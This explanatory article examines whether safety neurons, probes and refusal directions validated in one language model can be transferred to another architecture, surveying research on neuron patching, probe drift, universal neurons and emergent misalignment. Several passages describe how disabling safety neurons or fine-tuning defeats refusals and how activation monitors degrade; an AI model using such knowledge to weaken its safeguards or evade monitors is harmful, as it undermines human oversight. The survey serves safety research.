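# Transferring validated neurons between AI models of different architectures

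## What does it mean to transfer a validated neuron?

Transferring a validated neuron means moving a small component that a developer has tested and relies on, or just its function, from one AI model into another. Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a large language model (an AI model that generates text). Its engineers have found two hundred units that become active when a user asks for something dangerous and that cause the model to refuse. They have tested those units on thousands of prompts and recorded the results in a file that the company shows its auditors. The company now wants to move to a cheaper model with fewer layers and a different internal layout. It hopes to transfer the two hundred units and keep the file, so that it can deploy the new model sooner without repeating every test.

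Researchers have no settled name for such units, and "checkpoint neuron" is not an established term. A working definition is a neuron, or a small set of neurons, that someone has tested in one model and then uses in that model to check or control a behaviour. "Checkpoint" here has its everyday sense of a place where someone inspects what passes. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for a stored copy of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the phrase could also mean a neuron from a saved checkpoint that passed its tests. The difference matters for evidence because a saved checkpoint can pass every test as a whole without anyone having learned what a particular neuron in it does, in which case there is no tested neuron to transfer.

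The closest term in the literature is "safety neuron", which *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* and other papers use for neurons responsible for safe behaviour. No developer appears to have published a case of moving such neurons between models of different architectures to reuse test results. The closest work on neurons is *NeST* (2026), which retrains only a chosen set of safety neurons and stores the list so that a developer can reuse it on fine-tuned variants (copies given some further training) of the same base model. Bakker and Louizos (2026) are closer to the company's plan in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, where they propose that a developer validate a monitor on one model and reuse it when the model changes. Otherwise, the developer may have to collect labelled examples of the new model's internal activity, choose a layer,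 and fit and validate a new monitor. However, their monitor is a separate classifier that reads the model but has no part in producing its answers.

### Neurons, directions and the tools that use them

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit of a layer. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe it as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. That number, for a given input, is the neuron's activation. For a simple neuron the arithmetic is

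a = f(w · x + b)

where x is the incoming list, w the neuron's incoming weights, b a constant, and f a fixed function that in the plainest designs turns negative values into zero. The layer then multiplies the activation a by a second list, the neuron's outgoing weights v, and adds the result to what it passes on. Neurons of this kind sit in a language model's feed-forward layers. (Many recent models use a variant with two sets of incoming weights.)

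Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define neurons differently in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. For them, a neuron is any single row or column of any weight matrix, including the matrices of the attention layers, which move information between words. By their count, 77% of the safety neurons in Meta's Llama2-7B-Chat are in the attention layers, where the formula above has no neurons. Two companies that both refer to their "refusal neurons" may therefore mean different kinds of object.

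A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, their number and width, and how they connect. Most language models share a broad design called the transformer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The dimensions vary a great deal between models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models that have between 16 and 80 layers. Bakker and Louizos's experiments on trivia questions and safety use models whose residual streams have between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per token.

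A property often shows up across many neurons at once, and researchers then describe it by a direction, a vector in the space of activations. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction by averaging the residual stream separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then taking the difference between the two averages.

A direction can be used to detect a property or to control a model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the residual stream and a direction, then compares the score with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Steering changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations while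 the model runs. For example, adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

The direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best steers a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the part of the range that steered best was different from the part that detected best.

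A neuron's incoming weights act as a small probe on the residual stream, and its outgoing weights act as a small steering vector whose strength is the neuron's activation. Experiments on probes and steering are therefore relevant to the company's plan even when they don't transfer individual neurons.

Single neurons can also respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then test and try to transfer a feature instead of a neuron.

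### Four things that could move

Transferring a validated neuron could mean transferring its position, what it detects, the weights that compute it, or the evidence from testing it. The source is the model in which the neuron was validated, and the target is the model meant to receive it.

A neuron's position, such as unit 20,000 of layer 10, is the easiest thing to copy, but it is nearly useless between architectures. Google's Gemma-7B has 24,576 feed-forward neurons in each of its 28 layers, while Llama-2-7B has 11,008 in each of 32, so unit 20,000 does not exist in Llama. Equal sizes would not help much because, as Bakker and Louizos point out, two residual streams of the same width can use different bases, so the 500th number in one may be unrelated to the 500th number in the other. Positions go out of date even within one model, so *NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for making safety training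 more robust, periodically repeats its search for the safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning.

What a neuron detects depends less on layout. A unit in the target model could respond to the same prompts as the source neuron even if its position and weights are different, and an engineer can check this by running both models on the same inputs and comparing activations. The match might also be a direction spread over many target neurons. In that case, the company would have transferred the neuron's function but not the neuron itself, which may be all it needs.

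A neuron's weights can't be copied between models of different sizes, because 4,096 incoming weights do not fit a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Even when the sizes match, the bases differ, which is why, according to Sadeghi and Becker, a developer can't use one model's direction unchanged in another. The developer first needs an alignment map, a function that translates source activations into target activations and is fitted by running both models on the same inputs.

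Test evidence differs from the other three because it is a record about a system. It shows that a particular model met a particular criterion on a particular set of tests, and a behaviour with such a record is a validated behaviour. The record provides little evidence about conditions outside those tests. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for one language typically overlap by less than 30% with those for another, so a company that tested its refusal neurons in English has learned little about refusal in Thai.

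A validated neuron can keep its position, its weights and what it detects even when the evidence that validated it no longer holds. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and scored them again after routine updates to the models. These updates included fine-tuning and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The architecture never changed, so each probe kept its layer and its exact weights.

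Duan scored the probes for harmful prompts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The median AUC before the updates was 0.946 and the median drop was 0.024, so the typical probe still detected much the same thing. But a company that runs a monitor cares how many harmful prompts it catches while raising few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A file that records the old catch rate would now be wrong, even though the probe itself had not changed. Fine-tuning caused most of the decline and quantization very little. Probes for refusal held up best, with a median fall of about 3 points on the same measure.

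Duan's case concerns probes, but *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites earlier work that supports a similar conclusion for neurons in the narrow sense. In that work, freezing the safety neurons that a search had identified did not generally protect a model against an attacker who fine-tuned the rest.

### The chain of claims

For the company's plan to work, five claims have to hold:

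1. The neurons controlled the behaviour in the source.
2. A counterpart exists in the target.
3. The company can find that counterpart.
4. The counterpart has the same effect in the target.
5. An assessor accepts this as evidence about the target.

Each claim depends on the ones above it, so doubt accumulates. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five claims, given those before it, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true.

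A neuron in the source model that becomes active on dangerous requests may cause the model to refuse them, or it may just be active when the model refuses. To find out which, an engineer has to switch the neuron off, or force it on, and see whether the refusals change. If the company never did this, it can transfer the neuron as a detector of dangerous requests, but not as a validated way to control refusals.

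A transfer procedure can miss a counterpart that exists in the target model or return a match when there is none. Bakker and Louizos report that a probe carried over to a target can fail even when the property remains strongly readable there. A procedure that always returns the closest match will return one even if the target has no real counterpart.

To measure how closely the carried tool's effect matches that of the target's own tool, Armstrong and colleagues divide the first effect by the second, counting each from the baseline. They call this ratio recovery.

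recovery = (carried effect − baseline) / (own effect − baseline)

Suppose the new model refuses 4% of harmless prompts without intervention, 84% when engineers steer it with its own refusal direction, and 44% when they steer it with the old model's direction. Recovery is then (44 − 4) / (84 − 4), or 50%. To calculate this, the company must first find the new model's own refusal direction, which is part of the work it hoped to avoid.

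Neurons with different functions can also produce similar scores. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports the effects of switching off safety neurons in ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In eight models the neurons affected the decision to refuse, while the other two mainly lost their stock phrases of refusal. Software that detects refusals by searching for those phrases would count fewer refusals in both groups, so an engineer who looked only at that count could mistake a neuron that shapes wording for one that governs the decision.

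People and institutions decide whether to accept a transferred neuron, and no experiment can settle that for them. The assessor might be an internal safety team, a customer, or a regulator applying whatever duties the law attaches to a replaced model. Even if the new model has a perfect counterpart to the old neuron, the assessor still has only records of how the old model behaved and a separate argument that the new one is similar in the relevant respect. Duan recommends that developers revalidate their monitors by default after fine-tuning, which leaves the architecture unchanged. An assessor who takes that advice would be unlikely to ask for less when the whole architecture has changed.

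## How is a neuron shown to control a behaviour?

Only an intervention, such as switching a neuron off, can show that the neuron controls a behaviour. Language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so studies usually start by searching for candidates with a method that needs little compute, and then intervene on those candidates as a group.

### Finding safety neurons step by step

Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024; published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*) for three open models of about seven billion parameters: Meta's Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They made two versions of each model. The unaligned version was trained on ordinary chat conversations, and the aligned version was a copy trained further to favour less harmful answers. Their training method only rescaled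 the neurons' activations and left their weights unchanged, so the researchers could compare each neuron with itself across the two versions.

The search had four steps:

1. The unaligned model answered 200 prompts.
2. Both models read the same prompts and answers, and the researchers recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation at each token of the answers.
3. They gave each neuron a change score, the typical size of the difference between its two activations.
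4. They ranked the neurons by that score.

In symbols, with the average taken over all answer tokens:

change score = √ average of (unaligned activation − aligned activation)²

Fewer than 900 neurons in Llama2-7B scored above 0.1, so the safety training had left most of them nearly as they were.

A high change score shows that safety training altered a neuron's activity, but not that the neuron makes answers safer. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one run with values recorded in another. Earlier studies used patching to examine only the next token, but a refusal takes many tokens, so Chen and colleagues repeated the patching throughout the answer. At each step, they ran the aligned model on the text so far and stored the chosen neurons' activations. They then ran the unaligned model on the same text, replacing its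 activations for those neurons with the stored values, and added the token it produced to the text.

Answers became gradually safer as they patched more neurons from the top of the ranking. They report that patching about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the aligned model's safety. That is 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. The published abstract rounds these percentages to about 5%.

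They scored harmfulness on prompts from four benchmarks, using a separate model trained for the purpose. The table below gives the share of the gap between the unaligned and aligned versions that patching closed, calculated from these scores in the same way as recovery.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
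| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

On this measure, the share exceeds 90% in only three of the twelve cases, but the chosen neurons account for most of the difference in all twelve. The controls support a causal interpretation. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Patching blocks of 20,000 from further down the ranking had an effect that faded quickly.

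A company with a finished model may find this test hard to repeat, because the test requires an aligned and an unaligned version of the model whose neurons correspond. Chen and colleagues also say they don't know how full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, would affect the result. The patched neurons received their activations from the aligned model at every token, so the experiment shows what those neurons do when they have the right activations, but not that they would compute those activations in another network.

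### Why studies find different safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues needed only the finished, aligned model. For each harmful query, they measured how much a layer's output changed when they set one neuron's weights to zero, and they kept the neurons whose removal mattered on every query. They then switched off all of these neurons, about 0.5% of the total. In Llama2-7B-Chat, the average share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 4% to 87%. When they switched off the same number of random neurons instead, it was 6%. Average accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell only from 36.5% to 34.8% when they switched off the selected neurons. But they judged success by searching the answers for keywords, so some of the effect could come from neurons that shape the wording of a refusal.

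Their figure of under 1% of parameters doesn't contradict the 5% from Chen and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues looked only at feed-forward neurons and so could not have found the attention neurons that make up most of the other set. The methods also differ. Patching tests whether a set of neurons is sufficient to make an unaligned model safer, while removal tests whether an aligned model needs the set to stay safe. A model may need a few neurons that would do little for safety on their own.

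The studies also disagree about where safety neurons are. Zhao and colleagues found that switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers of Llama2-7B-Chat almost completely broke its safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues found safety neurons mainly in the deep layers of Llama2-7B. An engineer looking for safety neurons in a new model could therefore find them in early or deep layers, depending on the method.

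*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) groups current search methods into contrasting activations, scoring neurons by the effect of removing them, and training a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and researchers keep the neurons with large weights. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) instead selects neurons by how far their output pushes the residual stream along the refusal direction.

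*Tripwire* (2026), which proposes a stricter statistical search, argues that selection by classifier may pick neurons that are only correlated with the model's safety judgement, and that nothing limits the share of false picks. It also argues that selection by classifier fails to separate neurons specific to safety from those the model needs for everything. False picks are a serious problem because models have so many neurons. Llama2-7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, so a test that wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant ones could return about 3,500 of them.

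Chance also affects which neurons are selected. *NeST* reports that when the classifier was retrained from a different random seed, the overlap between the lists averaged 76.8%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list. Two lists of equal length with that overlap have about 87% of their entries in common. When the researchers kept the procedure the same but changed the source of harmful prompts, the overlap was above 90% for most models.

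### Do languages share safety neurons?

Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They found little overlap and concluded that safety does not carry over between languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the few shared neurons have an effect. They searched the attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B using jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safeguards.

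The candidate safety neurons for each language were the 3% in each layer whose removal changed the output most on jailbreak prompts, excluding any that ranked as highly on ordinary prompts. The shared safety neurons for Thai, for example, were the remaining candidates that appeared on both the English and Thai lists. These shared sets made up less than 0.3% of neurons.

Switching off the shared neurons raised the success rate of harmful prompts in languages other than English by about 6 to 12 percentage points, across two models and two benchmarks. Switching off random neurons raised it by at most 1.4 points. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised the success rate by between 26 and 37 points, though that average also includes English. The shared neurons therefore seem to account for only part of the safety behaviour, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two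 effects as comparable.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because two languages can have mostly different safety neurons and still rely on a few in common. Zhang and colleagues also note that the shared set differs from language to language, so they did not find one universal group.

The researchers then retrained only the English safety neurons, using safety examples translated into several languages. On one benchmark, the success rate of harmful prompts against Llama3.1-8B fell from 30% to 0.2%. Retraining the same number of random neurons on the same data lowered the rate to 5%, so much of the drop came from the data, regardless of which neurons were retrained. Switching neurons off gives clearer evidence of what they do than retraining them.

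Neurons that the company validated in English may therefore contribute to refusals in Thai, but only tests in Thai could show how much.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Researchers have applied similar methods to hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured the size of each feed-forward neuron's output relative to the output of its whole layer, concentrating on the words that contained the answer.

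They trained a classifier on these measurements to detect false answers, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up less than 0.1% of neurons in every model and as little as 0.001% in some.

The classifier separated true from false trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, its accuracy was 97% in Llama-3.3-70B but 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than with random neurons.

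Gao and colleagues then tested causation by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from zero to three. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady. As the factor grew, Gemma-3-4B gave in to objections more often at first and then less often.

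These neurons therefore seem to affect compliance in general, and the name "hallucination neuron" reflects how the researchers found them more than what they do. A developer who suppressed them to reduce false answers might also change how the model refuses. Gao and colleagues warn that simply suppressing or amplifying them is not enough for effective control, because the model must also stay helpful.

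### Why the evidence belongs to a neuron in its network

*From Detection to Refusal* points out that a feed-forward neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare different words. It can't find the harmful word in a prompt by itself, so it must transform safety signals that earlier parts of the network have already added to the residual stream. The same neuron would have no useful input in a network that doesn't produce those signals in the same form.

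A neuron's effect also depends on how later layers use its output. Chen and colleagues examined which words the outgoing weights of their top safety neurons promoted in Llama2-7B. Some neurons promoted words about food, and others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets. None of the top words was related to safety. Later layers presumably turn these outputs into safer answers, but the researchers did not establish how.

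One neuron can also serve several functions. Chen and colleagues trained one version of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 important neurons that both versions shared. When they replaced those neurons' activations in the safety-trained version with the activations from the helpfulness-trained version, the model became more helpful and less safe. The reverse replacement made the helpfulness-trained version safer and less helpful, and the pattern held in all three models. A list of neurons therefore doesn't fully describe a safety mechanism, because the same neurons push behaviour in opposite directions depending on their activations.

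The result also depends on the prompts. *SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searched for safety neurons separately in ten categories of harmful request. The share of neurons common to all the categories fell as more categories were added, then levelled off after six or seven. A company that searched only with requests about weapons would probably find these shared neurons and those specific to weapons, but it would miss those specific to other categories, such as fraud.

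Finally, other neurons can compensate for the ones an engineer removes. Suppose either of two groups of neurons is enough to trigger a refusal. Removing only one group would change nothing, so an engineer who tested each group separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A removal test that finds no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a large effect.

### How training spreads safety across neurons

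Wang and colleagues used training to create this kind of redundancy. Their method finds the feed-forward neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, freezes their weights, and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. Because the frozen neurons can't change, the others have to learn more of the safety behaviour. This is meant to keep the model safe even if someone disables the original neurons.

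The clearest result came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers compared a version trained with their method to one given ordinary safety training, and neither gave a harmful answer to any of 313 jailbreak prompts. When they switched off the safety neurons their search had identified, the version with ordinary training gave 255 harmful answers and the version trained with their method gave 56. The two versions differed greatly internally, despite having the same architecture and the same score on the standard test.

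The benefit varied between models. In Gemma-7B, both versions gave 23 harmful answers after the removal, so freezing neurons added nothing to ordinary safety training. The method may also reduce general ability. After three rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers after removal had fallen from 279 to 158, but the score on a grade-school mathematics test had dropped from 73.6% to 69.0%. Wang and colleagues describe general ability as stable, which is generous given that drop.

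Training as well as architecture therefore affects how concentrated a behaviour is. The company's new model might refuse as reliably as the old one without having a compact group of two hundred neurons responsible for refusal. A search for matching neurons could then fail even though the new model was safe.

### What a validation record should state

Because the result depends on many choices, a useful record has to let another engineer repeat the test and see its limits. It should identify the exact checkpoint, because the same neurons can play a different role after more training. It should also report side effects on both specific behaviours and general ability, because a general measure of language quality could miss the loss of helpfulness that Chen and colleagues found when they patched neurons for safety.

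The table sets out seven entries, with their test of Llama2-7B on one benchmark as an example.

| Entry | What it should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact saved checkpoint, and any second model that supplies activations | Llama2-7B after chat training, with activations from its aligned version |
| Location | What counts as a neuron, and the layer and number of each one | 20,000 feed-forward neurons, mostly in deep layers |
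| Selection method | The prompts, the score, the cut-off and any random seed | Top 20,000 by change score on 200 prompts |
| Intervention | What the engineers changed, to what values and at which tokens | The aligned model's activations replace the unaligned model's at every token of the answer |
| Test set | The prompts, languages and answer lengths, and how the engineers scored the answers | 200 BeaverTails prompts, answers of up to 128 tokens, scores from a separate model |
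| Effect | The change from the baseline, a comparison with random neurons, and the full effect available | Harm score falls from −2.4 to −12.0, against −11.8 for the aligned model; random neurons have no effect |
| Side effects | Changes in other behaviours and in general ability | Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, stays at 5.4 |

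## Do the same neurons reappear when one architecture is trained again?

Most neurons do not reappear. In the small language models that researchers have compared, only about 1% to 5% of neurons closely match a neuron in other runs of the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. Runs that share an architecture and training data differ only by chance, so this share is a rough upper limit on how many individual neurons could recur after a bigger change. The company's plan is harder because its new model also has a different architecture.

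### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another run

Engineers call the number that fixes a run's random choices its seed. Two runs with different seeds could compute exactly the same function and still number their neurons differently. Take a layer with two hidden neurons, whose combined output is

output = v₁ f(w₁ · x + b₁) + v₂ f(w₂ · x + b₂)

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming weights, constants and outgoing weights, changes the order of the sum but not the output. This holds for any reordering of the neurons in a layer, such as the 4,096 in each layer of GPT2-medium, an early OpenAI language model, and is called permutation symmetry. If neuron 500 detects dangerous requests in one training run, neuron 500 in another run is therefore no more likely to do so than any other neuron in that layer.

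An engineer can reorder hidden neurons but can't freely mix them, because f acts on each one separately. Suppose f turns negative values into zero and two neurons receive the values (1, −1), so the layer produces (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees before applying f gives (1.41, 0), which f leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The individual neurons are therefore meaningful axes, and it makes sense to look for one neuron's counterpart in another run.

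The residual stream has no such function acting on each of its numbers. Layers read from it with dot products and write to it by addition. If an engineer rotates the stream and also rotates all the weights that read from it or write to it, every dot product stays the same:

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

The model then produces the same outputs as before, although every number in its residual stream has changed. This rotation symmetry is exact only if the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream, treat all directions alike.

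### How many neurons recur

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for recurring neurons in five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran all five models on the same 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations had the highest correlation with it. A correlation of 1 means two neurons rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

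A search through 98,304 neurons will turn up some correlation by luck. To allow for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which is roughly a rotation, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best match after mixing)

A neuron with an average best match of 0.8, and 0.2 after mixing, would have an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say no cut-off is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and 4.2% in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT2-small.

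At these rates, between two and eight of the company's two hundred neurons would have a counterpart if they were a random sample. They aren't, and the study did not look at safety neurons, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The universal neurons tend to have simple functions. Many activate on one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 English letters have a neuron that responds most strongly to that letter. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine. Most universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. Their best matches are usually at a similar depth in the other model, which would narrow the search for them.

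Some recurring neurons also have recognisable effects. When Gurnee and colleagues increased the activation of one neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium, the model became less certain about the next token but barely changed its ranking of the candidates. They found a similar neuron in GPT2-small. But for most of the universal neurons, the only evidence is that they activate on the same text, which is weaker than the evidence of control that the company needs.

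Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates within the same model. The researchers counted 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. A search could therefore return several good matches for one source neuron.

### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five runs of GPT-2 Small through training, using 5 million tokens of text. A quarter of the way through, 4.7% of neurons were already universal by the same 0.5 cut-off, and by three quarters the share had risen to 5.7%. The cut-off affects this share more than the stage of training does. At the last stage, the share is 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

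Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers. Neurons keep their index numbers within a single run, so this persistence lets a developer follow a neuron through training, but it doesn't help find that neuron in a different run.

Nandan and colleagues also found that the models' predictions changed substantially when they switched off the universal neurons, especially those in the first layer. The predictions changed very little when they switched off all the non-universal neurons. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. Taken at face value, this would mean that about 94% of feed-forward neurons contribute almost nothing to the predictions, which is surprising because Gurnee and colleagues warn that studying a small set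 of individual neurons ignores most of a network's computation.

Both studies used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than the models companies deploy. Larger models may produce more similar outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities diverged sharply partway through training, then gradually converged again, more quickly in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. The models also agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four models with different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale internal structure, along with differences of unknown origin. Neither finding shows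 that individual neurons match, since models can have similar outputs and general organisation while using different neurons.

### One algorithm, different neurons

Toy tasks show how this can happen, because researchers can work out nearly everything a small network does. The most closely studied task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 12, this is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

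In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved the task by placing each number on a circle and adding the two angles. Zhong and colleagues then reported that changing the attention layer led to a different method, which averages the two points on the circle instead. They named the methods Clock and Pizza. For inputs a and b, the attention layer would pass on

Clock: (cos θ(a + b), sin θ(a + b))

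Pizza: ½ (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

where θ = 2πf/n. The whole number f is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to n − 1 wrap around the circle, and a network normally uses several frequencies at once. The Pizza average depends on how far apart a and b are as well as on their sum, so later layers have to correct for the distance. If both reports were right, one task could produce two different algorithms.

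Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 and grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks, each group's values formed the same flat disc, the shape expected under Pizza. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The team also found this disc in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released.

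Architecture still made a difference. A network that received the two numbers side by side rather than combined formed a doughnut-shaped surface that needed four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the doughnut and the disc as the same family of solutions, since the disc is a flattened doughnut. That is reasonable as a description of the algorithm, but an engineer matching neurons between the two networks would still have to deal with the difference.

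In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose one algorithm for all these networks. It resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to find a number from several remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The networks' neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted networks of one to four layers, with and without attention.

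The frequencies can vary from run to run. With n = 59 there are 29 possible frequencies, and the networks in the earlier studies used only three to seven. If two runs each used five random frequencies, they would share fewer than one on average. Over all possible inputs, two first-layer neurons with different frequencies have a correlation of zero before f is applied. A search by correlation might therefore find almost no matching neurons between two networks that run the same algorithm.

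The same two researchers led both papers, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Unlike refusal, modular addition has an exact right answer and a known mathematical structure. The toy results still show that failing to find matching neurons is weak evidence that a function is missing.

### Are residual streams randomly rotated?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, makes the strong claim that runs of one architecture compute the same function in residual stream coordinates that differ by a completely random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small model whose residual stream has 512 numbers per token.

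McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run, used it to rebuild the activations of the others, and scored the results by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The scores were negative from the third layer onwards. They rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 when McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of runs at each point in the network. The fitted rotations resembled randomly drawn ones on two statistical measures.

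Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run and compared their dictionary columns without rotating them. Each feature's column is the direction that the autoencoder adds to the residual stream when the feature is active. At intermediate layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation between runs would scramble the columns too, and the best match would then be only about 0.16, the value expected for unrelated directions with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

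McCann explains this by proposing that the columns agree while the part of the autoencoder that reads the activations is in a rotated frame. However, both parts work in the same residual stream, so a rotation of the stream should affect both. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random columns and changed only a little in training, in which case the high similarity would reveal little about the models. This is a guess, because McCann does not state how the autoencoders were initialised.

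A high reconstruction score also doesn't show that the features mean the same thing in both runs. In a smaller model trained to check brackets, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same average and correlations as real activations, and it still scored 0.94 to 0.98. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two runs from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which still leaves much of the difference between the runs.

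The bracket models also show that models can behave alike even when their components play different roles. McCann gave several of them identical input and output weights and compared how much performance fell when each of ten components was removed. The models behaved almost identically, but the effects of removing components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between models.

McCann's results suggest that a direction can fail to carry over unchanged even between two runs of one architecture. McCann tested three steering directions in the Pythia models, and all three had larger effects on the outputs of other runs than on those of the run they came from. McCann recommends rotating such directions before transferring them, but did not report testing this on the Pythia models.

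### Models with a common parent

Neurons can keep their positions when two models are fine-tuned from the same parent. Both models start with the same weights, so neuron 500 is at first the same neuron in each, and the residual streams share coordinates. This allowed Chen and colleagues to copy activations neuron by neuron from an aligned version of a model into an unaligned one.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three such siblings in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the narrow examples a model was fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, freezing the parent's weights and training small additions to them.

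They compared attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. For each sibling, they copied the output of one head at a time into the parent and measured how far this pushed the residual stream towards a direction for misaligned answers. They ranked 368 heads by this effect. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three siblings. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,000.

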